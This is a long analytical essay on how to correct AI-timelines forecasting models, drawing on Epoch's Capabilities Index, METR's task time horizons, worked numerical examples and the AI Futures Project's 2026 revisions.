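The central run of Davidson's model gave a date of 2040. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with Epoch's growth rates, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the date moved to 2030. But Crox also guessed that the AI of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for limits on spending and gave 2030 as the mean of scenarios that ranged from 2026 to 2035. Measured growth therefore explains only about half of the change. The rest comes from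 a judgement about present automation, which is much harder to check.

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had corrected Cotra's model by adding a constant instead of repairing the growth rate. Suppose also that the target was 12 orders of magnitude above the 2020 level of effective compute. At 3.6-fold annual growth, effective compute reaches the target in 2041. Raising the 2025 level to the observed value but keeping the old growth rate moves the date to 2037, while replacing the old rate with the observed one moves it to 2031. The level correction is exactly right in 2025, but the forecast then falls behind by another factor of three every year.

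The forecaster could instead add a constant to the growth rate so that the total comes to 10.7-fold. This also gives 2031, but repairing the parameter is better because the constant distorts the answers to "what if?" questions. If a policy stopped all growth in computing power, effective compute in the repaired model would still grow threefold a year through better algorithms. In the model with the constant it would grow almost fourfold, because the constant would still include the correction for the error in computing power.

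Using a range of values for the growth rate would have made the original error less serious. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Two years after she published it, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that it was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and the price of computation as single fixed values. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

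### The break of 2024

The best candidate for a real shift is a speed-up in 2024. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the task time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

Epoch AI found a similar change in its Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the index growing by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. Even after a penalty for its extra parameters, the bent line fitted better than a straight one in 80–90%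 of resampled versions of the data. But the bend could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the growth rate could have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The same method found a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024.

A smooth curve might have fitted as well as a bend, and Epoch had not tested one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did so in April, with four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% task time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives the model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each:

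| Curve | Growth it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two constant rates, with a possible jump between them |
| A line with at most one bend | Constant, or one change of rate |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | Accelerating at a steady rate |
| Power law | Accelerating |
| Exponential | Accelerating in proportion to past gains |
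| Hyperbola | Infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's measure, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

Epoch compared the curves by how accurately they forecast. It fitted each one to the earliest data, forecast the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the root mean squared error for the six months after each forecast origin. To test whether the ranking was stable, Epoch also dropped single observations or 10% blocks of days. The main conclusions held when it repeated the whole exercise with four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large developers.

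Three of the four measures had accelerated. For these, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on an exact growth rate. It also warned that "reasoning" covers several changes that happened within the same few months. Developers let models use more computing power to answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

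On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted new lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the slower rate. This jump helps explain why the earlier analysis placed the bend before any reasoning model existed. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level. The two new lines cross in February 2024.

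Adding a constant would not have been enough here either. Extending the non-reasoning line from September 2024 gives 144 points for June 2026, when the record was 162.5. Adding the initial jump of 4.7 points would still have left the forecast 14 points too low. The growth rate had changed too, and the forecaster could have estimated the new rate only from data after the break.

### New tasks for old models

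Some apparent changes in AI progress come from changes to the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of the tasks behind its measure that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. People had done and timed only five of those 31, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

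METR then rescored 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Because the old models' horizons fell and the new ones' rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. In a timelines model that requires ten more doublings, as Jurkovic's did, this alone brings the forecast date forward by about 11 months, although no AI system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The new doubling time is within the uncertainty range of the old one.

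The revision would also have produced a false residual. Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted the 138 minutes that METR first reported for GPT-5. METR's revised figure was 214 minutes, which would make the forecast look too low by 0.63 doublings, or nearly three months of progress. An intercept correction would add this error to the next forecast. The forecaster should instead refit the model to revised figures for the whole record before calculating the residual. This wasn't fully possible, because METR did not rescore any models from before 2023. For the period since 2019, it combined old figures for the earliest models with new ones for the rest, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days.

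The latest figures are also the least certain, and an intercept correction depends on them most. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is a little over two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the new rate. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements, according to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

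Epoch's index scores for the same models can change too. In the data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By September 2026, with more benchmark results, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. In November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for estimating the index. A forecaster should therefore recalculate an old forecast from the new data before comparing it with a new index value.

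### Whether capability has a natural scale

Even if nobody revised the tests, whether measured progress accelerates would depend on the scale. Progress with a constant doubling time is steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in minutes. METR's revised figures give GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. In minutes, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In doublings, it is a tenth as large. Both calculations are correct, and the data don't determine which one measures capability.

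The Capabilities Index has the same problem, and Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". The index's method assumes that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises relative to the test's difficulty. This assumption determines how far apart the models are on the scale. A stretched scale that kept the models in the same order could fit the scores equally well if the curves changed shape to match.

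So an acceleration could come from the tests. If the benchmarks introduced around 2024 separate strong models more sharply than the older ones did, the same gain in ability would produce a larger gain in scores. The index allows for such differences, but only if the S-shaped curve is right for all the tests. METR's trend could also bend when models move from its many short tasks to its set of much longer ones. The agreement between the two measures about 2024 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

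I don't think this argument explains the whole break, 

because the jump came just when developers changed how they trained their models. It does make the size of the break uncertain. A timelines model can work with an arbitrary scale as long as its present value, its growth rate and its milestone all use the same one and nobody changes it in between.

The acceleration may also be real but narrow. Epoch points out that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these fields, and computers can check answers in them automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. For a milestone such as the automation of coding, the faster trend is probably the right one. It is weaker evidence about research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately, so a forecaster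 who raised the growth rate of both would go beyond the evidence.

### The case for a plateau

Some researchers read the same data as a sign that progress may soon level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the task time horizons of 15 record-setting models. Such a curve rises ever faster until an inflection point, then slows and approaches a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted the same kind of curve in 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future.

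The S-shaped curve had a root mean squared error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring error in minutes gives most of the weight to the latest models, since GPT-4's whole horizon was only about 5 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also measured the errors on the same data used for the fit, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

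An S-shaped curve is at half its final height at the inflection point. Models from around June 2025, where the simple curve has its inflection point, had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the curve levels off at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already exceeded that limit with a horizon of 289 minutes on METR's old tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the date printed on the paper, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

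Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic ability of AI models and one for the gain from reasoning. The curve for basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Each new technology takes over as the last one slows down, so the product of the curves can look exponential for years. Progress then stops unless someone finds another technology. The model agrees with Epoch's finding that reasoning models follow their own trend, and differs only on how long that trend will last.

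The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so only later data can distinguish them. Epoch's April study could not have done so, because six of its eight curves can't slow down and none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling. METR's tasks can't distinguish them either if horizons are above 16 hours. A test that is too easy for the best models may even make progress appear to plateau.

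Epoch's index and METR's November estimate show no sign of a plateau so far. On 1 September 2026 the index's record, set in June, still stood at 162.5 points, below the reasoning trend's 165.2, but it had lasted 12 weeks and an earlier record had lasted 15. By mid-November two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR argues against fitting S-shaped curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good fit to an exponential can't show that there is no ceiling.

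### How many data points would be enough

Reasoning models set a new record on Epoch's index about every 53 days, and the records scatter around their line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the growth rate fell from 14 points a year back to 6, a forecaster would need four new records, or about seven months, before the estimated new rate was about two standard errors below the old one. A fall from 14 to 10 would take six records, or about ten months. These estimates assume that the forecaster already knows the old rate and the date of the change, so in practice it would take longer, as with the general tests for breaks described earlier.

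More records on the same index can't show whether AI or the measurement changed, because either could bend the line in the same way. For that, the forecaster needs old models scored on the new test, or a second test of a different kind:

| Diagnosis | Pattern of the errors | Evidence that would confirm it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Same direction since the first forecast | Direct measurements of the parameter, ideally from before the forecast too | Replace the parameter, using all the data |
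| Real shift | Same direction since some later date | Several new results after that date, on different kinds of test | Re-estimate the growth rate from data after the date |
| Changed measurement | Errors that appear when the test changes | Old models scored on the new test | Recalculate the whole record, then look for remaining errors |

To tell a wrong parameter from a shift, the forecaster also needs enough data from before the suspected date of the shift, and there is little such data for AI. Epoch's latest analysis has ten non-reasoning records over two years. Its measures also rely on many of the same models, so three accelerating measures are not three independent observations. Epoch says the main limitation of its study was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models, and it would like to add some from outside programming and mathematics.

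## Correcting a timelines model: a worked example

After deciding why a timelines model's forecast was wrong, a forecaster must choose which of the model's numbers to correct. A small model shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. Its numbers are illustrative, but the two doubling times are similar to those METR has found for task time horizon.

In the model, AI capability doubles every 7 months, a rate of about 0.143 doublings a month. The milestone is 10 doublings above the model's value for today, so the model puts it 70 months away. New measurements then show that capability is one doubling above the model's value, and that recent doublings took 4 months each, a rate of 0.25 doublings a month.

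If the model was accurate until the pace changed, the change in pace explains both findings. Capability has since gained 0.25 − 0.143 = 0.107 doublings a month on the model, so it took a little over nine months to get one doubling ahead. All the evidence for the faster pace therefore comes from about nine months, in which capability doubled between two and three times.

### Four dates from the same data

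The forecaster can add the residual of one doubling to the level and keep the old growth rate, which is an ordinary intercept correction. The forecaster can instead replace the old growth rate with the recent one, much as a differenced model does. As a compromise, the forecaster can let the excess growth of 0.107 fade by 5% a month, like the tailing-off correction in Clements and Hendry's comparison.

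| Correction | Doublings left | Doublings a month | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.143 | 70 |
| Level | 9 | 0.143 | 63 |
| Level, plus a fading growth excess | 9 | 0.25 at first, falling towards 0.143 | 49 |
| Level and growth | 9 | 0.25 | 36 |

The fading case takes one more step. After t months, the excess has added

0.107 × (1 − 0.95^t) / 0.05

doublings, which can never exceed 2.14. At the old rate, 2.14 doublings take 15 months, so the fading excess can bring the date forward from 63 months to 48 at the earliest. By month 49 the old rate has supplied 7 doublings and the excess almost 2.

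Correcting only the level changes the forecast date by 7 months compared with making no correction. Correcting the growth rate as well changes the date by 27 months compared with correcting only the level. So the form of the correction matters more here than the decision to correct. The date also depends on how fast the excess fades. It would be 42 months away if the excess faded by 2% a month, and 56 months away if it faded by 10% a month.

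Nine months of data can't show how fast the excess will fade, so the forecaster has to judge that from the cause of the excess. If a developer got ahead of trend with one unusually large training run, growth should slow again until the supply of chips catches up. If developers have found a better way to train, the faster rate may last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post, plots three paths for task time horizon: the original 7-month doubling, a newer 3.5-month doubling, and a return from the newer rate to the original by the end of 2026. The third path is equivalent to a fading correction. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR instead found progress getting faster.

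An excess can also grow without any change in the underlying trends. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. A forecast that extended the 2025 growth rate would have been too low in 2026. Forecasting the two companies separately would have avoided the error without any correction.

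### Adding research feedback

The model so far has a constant or slowing pace. Now suppose that AI speeds up AI research, so that the pace rises steadily with each doubling and reaches three times its starting value at the milestone. Call the pace now a, the pace at the milestone b, and the doublings left D. Adding up the time that each small step takes gives:

months to the milestone = D × ln(b / a) / (b − a)

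With the level corrected, D is 9. The growth correction can go into this model in two ways, which give different dates:

| Treatment of the faster growth | Pace now | Pace at the milestone | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.143 | 0.429 | 34.6 |
| Constant of 0.107 added to the growth rate | 0.25 | 0.536 | 24.0 |
| Base rate rescaled from 0.143 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 19.8 |

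Without feedback, both corrections would give 36 months. With feedback, they give different results, because feedback multiplies the base rate. If the forecaster adds a constant, AI triples the old base rate of 0.143 but not the extra 0.107. If the forecaster rescales the base rate, AI triples both.

The first version suits an excess that AI researchers can't speed up, such as a larger supply of chips under contracts already signed. The second suits an excess that comes from research itself, such as a better method for finding improvements. As in the factory example, the choice also changes how much the model predicts a policy would move the date.

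Correcting growth shortens the timeline by 27 months without feedback, but by only 11 to 15 months with it, because AI's help makes the later doublings quick even without the correction.

The table also restarts the feedback at the corrected level, but it doesn't have to, because in many models AI's contribution depends on its capability. If the pace triples over the original 10 doublings, an AI that is one doubling ahead should already be raising the pace by 20%. Correcting the level alone then gives 32.1 months instead of 34.6, and explains part of the faster growth without a correction to the growth rate.

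### Counting the same speed-up twice

Both growth corrections rest on the assumption that feedback caused none of the recent speed-up. If AI's help instead caused all of it, the base rate is still 0.143, and AI already multiplies it by 1.75. If feedback triples the base rate by the milestone, as in the model, the pace rises from 0.25 now to 0.429, and the milestone is 27.2 months away.

Rescaling the base rate gave 19.8 months because it took a pace that already included AI's help and multiplied it by three. The pace at the milestone was then 5.25 times the rate people would manage alone, whereas the model's own figure was 3. Adding a constant made a smaller version of the same error, giving a pace of 3.75 times the human rate and a date about three months too early.

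To avoid this, the forecaster should compare the observed pace with the model's full pace, including feedback, rather than with its base rate. If the model already has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.75 today, the growth residual is zero and needs no correction. If the model has no such effect yet, but AI caused the speed-up, then feedback has arrived earlier or is stronger than the model predicted. The forecaster should then correct the feedback equation, but the residual alone doesn't show whether the pace at the milestone will still be three times the base rate or much more.

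Lifland and colleagues found an error of this kind in the AI Futures Model and fixed it in August 2026. The earlier version estimated how much effective compute each improvement in AI requires by comparing the observed pace of progress with the growth in effective compute that human researchers would have produced alone. That growth is easier to simulate and had once been close to the actual growth. By 2026 AI was helping noticeably, so effective compute was growing faster than that, and the estimate was too low. Because the model's forecasts did include AI's help, they put milestones too early. If AI were adding 20% to the growth of effective compute, the forecast time to a given milestone would be about a sixth too short.

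How much of the real speed-up comes from AI is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so a forecaster who averages over the past year mixes two periods with different causes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the 80% with METR's estimate that the overall pace had doubled, and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

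Applied to the small model, such a share gives a way to split the correction. The table divides the 1.75-fold speed-up between AI's help and a faster base rate, in logarithms so that the parts add up, and keeps the assumption that feedback triples the base rate by the milestone:

| Share of the speed-up caused by AI | Base rate | Pace at the milestone | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
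| All | 0.143 | 0.429 | 27.2 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.479 | 25.5 |
| Half | 0.189 | 0.567 | 23.3 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 19.8 |

The forecast date is later when AI has already contributed more, because the table holds the final multiplier at 3. Evidence that AI speeds up its own development usually makes people expect the milestone sooner. A forecaster who thinks this evidence should raise the multiplier can raise it, but that is a separate judgement about the future that the recent pace doesn't measure.

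One impressive system can also affect a forecast twice. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time, partly because of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. He also cut the task time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change may be justified if Opus 4.6 can do things that its measured horizon doesn't reflect. But a threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the faster pace in the example, so the forecaster should know which abilities justify it.

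### How far to trust the faster pace

If the recent growth rate is estimated at 0.25 doublings a month with a standard error of 0.03, then one standard error either way puts the date without feedback between 9 / 0.28 = 32 months and 9 / 0.22 = 41 months away. The range is lopsided around the central estimate of 36 months because the time left is the number of remaining doublings divided by the growth rate, so raising the rate moves the date less than lowering it by the same amount.

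A standard error of 0.03 requires fairly good data. A forecaster could get it from ten model releases, one a month, whose scores scatter around the trend by 0.27 doublings, or about one month's progress. With only the last five releases, the standard error rises to about 0.085 and the range widens to 27 to 55 months. The excess of 0.107 is only slightly larger than this error, so it barely passes the break-even rule. The forecaster should then add only about 60% of the excess, according to the earlier formula for partial correction, which gives a date 43 months away.

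The error in the level matters much less. A scatter of 0.27 doublings shifts the date by about one month at the faster pace.

Feedback narrows the range of dates but adds an assumption about how much AI will speed up the pace, which no past data can test. With the base rate rescaled, growth rates from 0.22 to 0.28 give dates 18 to 22 months away. The central date would be 25 months away if AI only doubled the pace by the milestone, and 17 months away if AI quadrupled it.

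Estimates of the real speed-up vary far more than these standard errors. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks. It also falls from 2-fold to 1.4-fold when they include models from other developers. If the small model's 7-month doubling time is the old pace, these figures give:

| Acceleration | Months per doubling | Months to the milestone, without feedback |
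|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 6.4 | 57 |
| 1.4-fold | 5.0 | 45 |
| 2-fold | 3.5 | 32 |
| 2.9-fold | 2.4 | 22 |

Outsiders can't narrow this range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### One event, years away

No published forecast seems to apply intercept correction, under that name, to an AI timelines model, although an overlooked technical paper might. AI forecasters do revise levels and growth rates, and in their November update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues keep only the simulated futures that match the observed speed-up. But nobody has tested the econometric rules on AI milestones, so the case for them has to come from economics.

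Most of the economic evidence covers forecasts one quarter to three years ahead. The longest test described earlier, Chevillon's, reached five years. He forecast growth in output and industrial production, inflation, and short-term interest rates in six large economies, using autoregressions fitted to 40 quarters at a time. He compared a standard model, a model fitted separately for each forecast horizon, and corrected versions of both. The correction, described earlier, used the error in an old forecast of the current value.

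| Forecast horizon | Series for which a corrected model forecast best, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 19 |
| 5 quarters | 19 |
| 10 quarters | 17 |
| 20 quarters | 15 |

The uncorrected standard model came first in only four of the 88 comparisons. This is encouraging for correction at long forecast horizons, but the models were forecasting growth rates and interest rates. A timelines model has to forecast the accumulated level, where a small error in growth adds up over the years.

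Chevillon shows that when a growing series has shifted recently, his correction removes all the bias if the forecast horizon is no longer than the time since the shift. Beyond that point, the bias grows with every extra period. The small model forecasts 36 months ahead, but its residual of one doubling reflects only nine months of faster growth. The level correction adds only the doubling already gained, so its forecast for month 36 would be 3.9 doublings too low if the new pace lasts.

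In his simulations, the advantage of correction also became unreliable when the forecast horizon approached half the length of the record. METR's record of task time horizons begins with models from 2019, so half its length is about three and a half years. Most dates in the first table are further away than that.

A milestone also happens only once, whereas an official forecaster who publishes twice a year can eventually check whether intercept correction reduced its errors overall. The argument from expected error still applies to a single event, but it requires knowing how often shifts occur and how large they are, and there is no long record for AI from which to estimate this.

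The capability of the best available model also rises in jumps. Suppose that one developer leads the field and releases a model every 7 months, each a full doubling better than the last. Capability then stays flat between releases. It is half a doubling above a smooth line through the middle of the steps on release day, and half a doubling below that line just before the next release. A forecaster who corrects the forecast to match capability on release day moves the predicted date 3.5 months earlier, while one who does so just before the next release moves it 3.5 months later, even though the trend is the same. Comparing release days only with other release days avoids the problem, provided the releases come at fairly regular intervals.

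Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies similar reasoning to real models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, but this was only a modest reason to change the forecast, because some models are bound to be large jumps. The case became stronger when Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. In econometric terms, the second residual with the same sign raised the probability of a shift.

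Jumps also make a change in level hard to distinguish from a change in growth. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress took a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and that its pace did not change. That account no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are included. In the small model, the forecast date is 63 months away if there was a single step and 36 months away if the pace increased. Most outside forecasters see only the public models and learn about the others late, if at all.

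A forecaster might hope to reduce the noise by averaging residuals from several benchmarks, but these rate many of the same models, so their residuals move together. If p measures each have a residual variance of σ² and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (p − 1) × ρ) / p

Four unrelated measures would cut the variance by 75%. With a correlation of 0.8, four measures cut it by only 15%.

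The choice of weights can matter more than the number of measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened. With the predictions grouped into categories, progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average. With each prediction weighted equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the grouped figures were the better guide, but a residual that can change this much with the weighting is a poor basis for a precise correction.

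### Scoring what can be scored

Forecasters measure capability again with every release, so they can correct the quantities on the way to the milestone and check those corrections within months. The next table gives what each version of the small model implies for the near future, in doublings above the level observed today:

| Forecast | After 6 months | After 12 months | Months to the milestone |
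|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.1 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Level corrected | 0.9 | 1.7 | 63 |
| Level, plus a fading growth excess | 1.4 | 2.7 | 49 |
| Level and growth corrected | 1.5 | 3.0 | 36 |
| With feedback, speed-up all due to AI | 1.6 | 3.4 | 27 |
| With feedback, constant added | 1.7 | 3.7 | 24 |
| With feedback, base rate rescaled | 1.8 | 4.3 | 20 |

The uncorrected model's six-month forecast is still below the level that AI has already reached, so the model can be rejected without waiting for more data. Six months of data would help a lot in deciding between the level correction and the growth correction, because their forecasts would then be 0.64 doublings apart, more than twice the scatter of a single release.

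Other pairs take longer to separate. The forecasts with a fading and a lasting growth excess differ by only 0.08 doublings after six months, though their milestone dates are 13 months apart. The gap is 0.3 doublings after a year, about the scatter of one release, and a full doubling after two years. By then, a forecaster who expected the lasting excess would have only a year left to prepare. Among the last three rows, it will probably take about a year of data to separate the rescaled base rate from the version in which AI explains the whole speed-up.

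A forecaster can also measure some of the model's inputs directly. For the simpler model published by METR, Thomas Kwa suggests ways to estimate how much AI research is automated and how fast that share rises. These include repeated randomised trials of how much AI speeds up developers, listing the tasks that become automated each year, and giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones. Such repeated measurements would help with double counting, because they track AI's contribution separately from the overall pace.

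The forecaster should also publish the corrected and uncorrected forecasts together, as McNees wanted economic forecasters to do. For a timelines model, that means showing the level, the growth rate and the feedback separately, as the table does. A reader who sees only "36 months" can't tell that 7 of the 34 months between it and the original date come from a measured gap in the level, and that the other 27 depend on assuming that nine months of faster growth will continue for three years.

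Residuals cannot correct the assumption that the milestone requires 10 doublings. If it really requires 12, every version of the model would do just as well on its six-month and twelve-month checks, but its date would be too early by 14 months at the old pace or 8 months at the faster pace. Better growth data would not reveal this error.

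## Rescaling the pace and filtering simulated futures

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026, and three of the revisions each used a different kind of correction. In February it slowed the pace of its AI 2027 scenario. In April it shortened its estimate of how long task time horizon takes to double. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, it kept only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence. These revisions are the closest thing to a real test of correction on AI forecasts, though nobody designed them as an experiment.

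### Grading AI 2027

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each one a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They settled on about 0.65 for the quantitative predictions overall and raised this to about 0.75 in July, after more data came in. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

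The single figure covers measures that differed widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to go from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with about two in the scenario. But the company's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

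The grade for task time horizon depended on which curve was treated as the prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published chart, which contained an error.

A scenario is also an awkward standard for measuring bias. In a note added later to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. They had therefore given better than even odds to slower progress than the scenario depicted. They expected a pace below 100%, so only part of the 35% shortfall counts as an error in their forecasts.

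### Stretching the calendar

In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked out that at 65% of the pace this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation divides the time since publication in April 2025 by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

This is a multiplicative correction. An additive one would have measured the delay so far and added it to every later date. Nine months of 2025 had passed since publication, and at 65% they contained about six months of the scenario's progress, a delay of three months. The two corrections give different takeoffs:

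| Correction | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
| Three-month delay added | April 2027 | April 2028 | 12 months |
| Pace of 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| Pace of 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| Pace of 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |

Adding a delay doesn't change takeoff speed, but dividing by the pace slows takeoff in the same proportion as everything else. That would be right if whatever held back progress in 2025 also held back research feedback. But AI was still doing little of the research in 2025, so that year's data contain almost no information about feedback. The longer takeoff in the last row therefore comes from the form of the correction, not from the data.

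Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect the 65% to hold steady either, because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in later years. When they used the AI Futures Model to adjust for this, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The corrected scenario still had coding automated earlier than their own median forecasts, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

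### Shorter doubling times

Seven weeks later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts the other way. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of task time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings then take 40 or 45 months instead of 55. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier.

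In the terms of the worked example, they replaced the growth rate rather than adding a residual to the level. Newly evaluated models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, which supported the change. But the team had also switched to METR's revised set of tasks. The new tasks alone had cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, about as large a change as either forecaster made. Much of the April revision may therefore reflect a better measurement of an old growth rate. That is a good reason to change the rate, but not evidence that AI progress had sped up that spring.

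The team cited the February grading as support for the earlier dates, because progress at 65% of the AI 2027 pace would still lead to an Automated Coder in 2028.

### What METR found at Anthropic

By August, according to Lifland and colleagues, events were progressing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. METR then published its assessment, on which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models.

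Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

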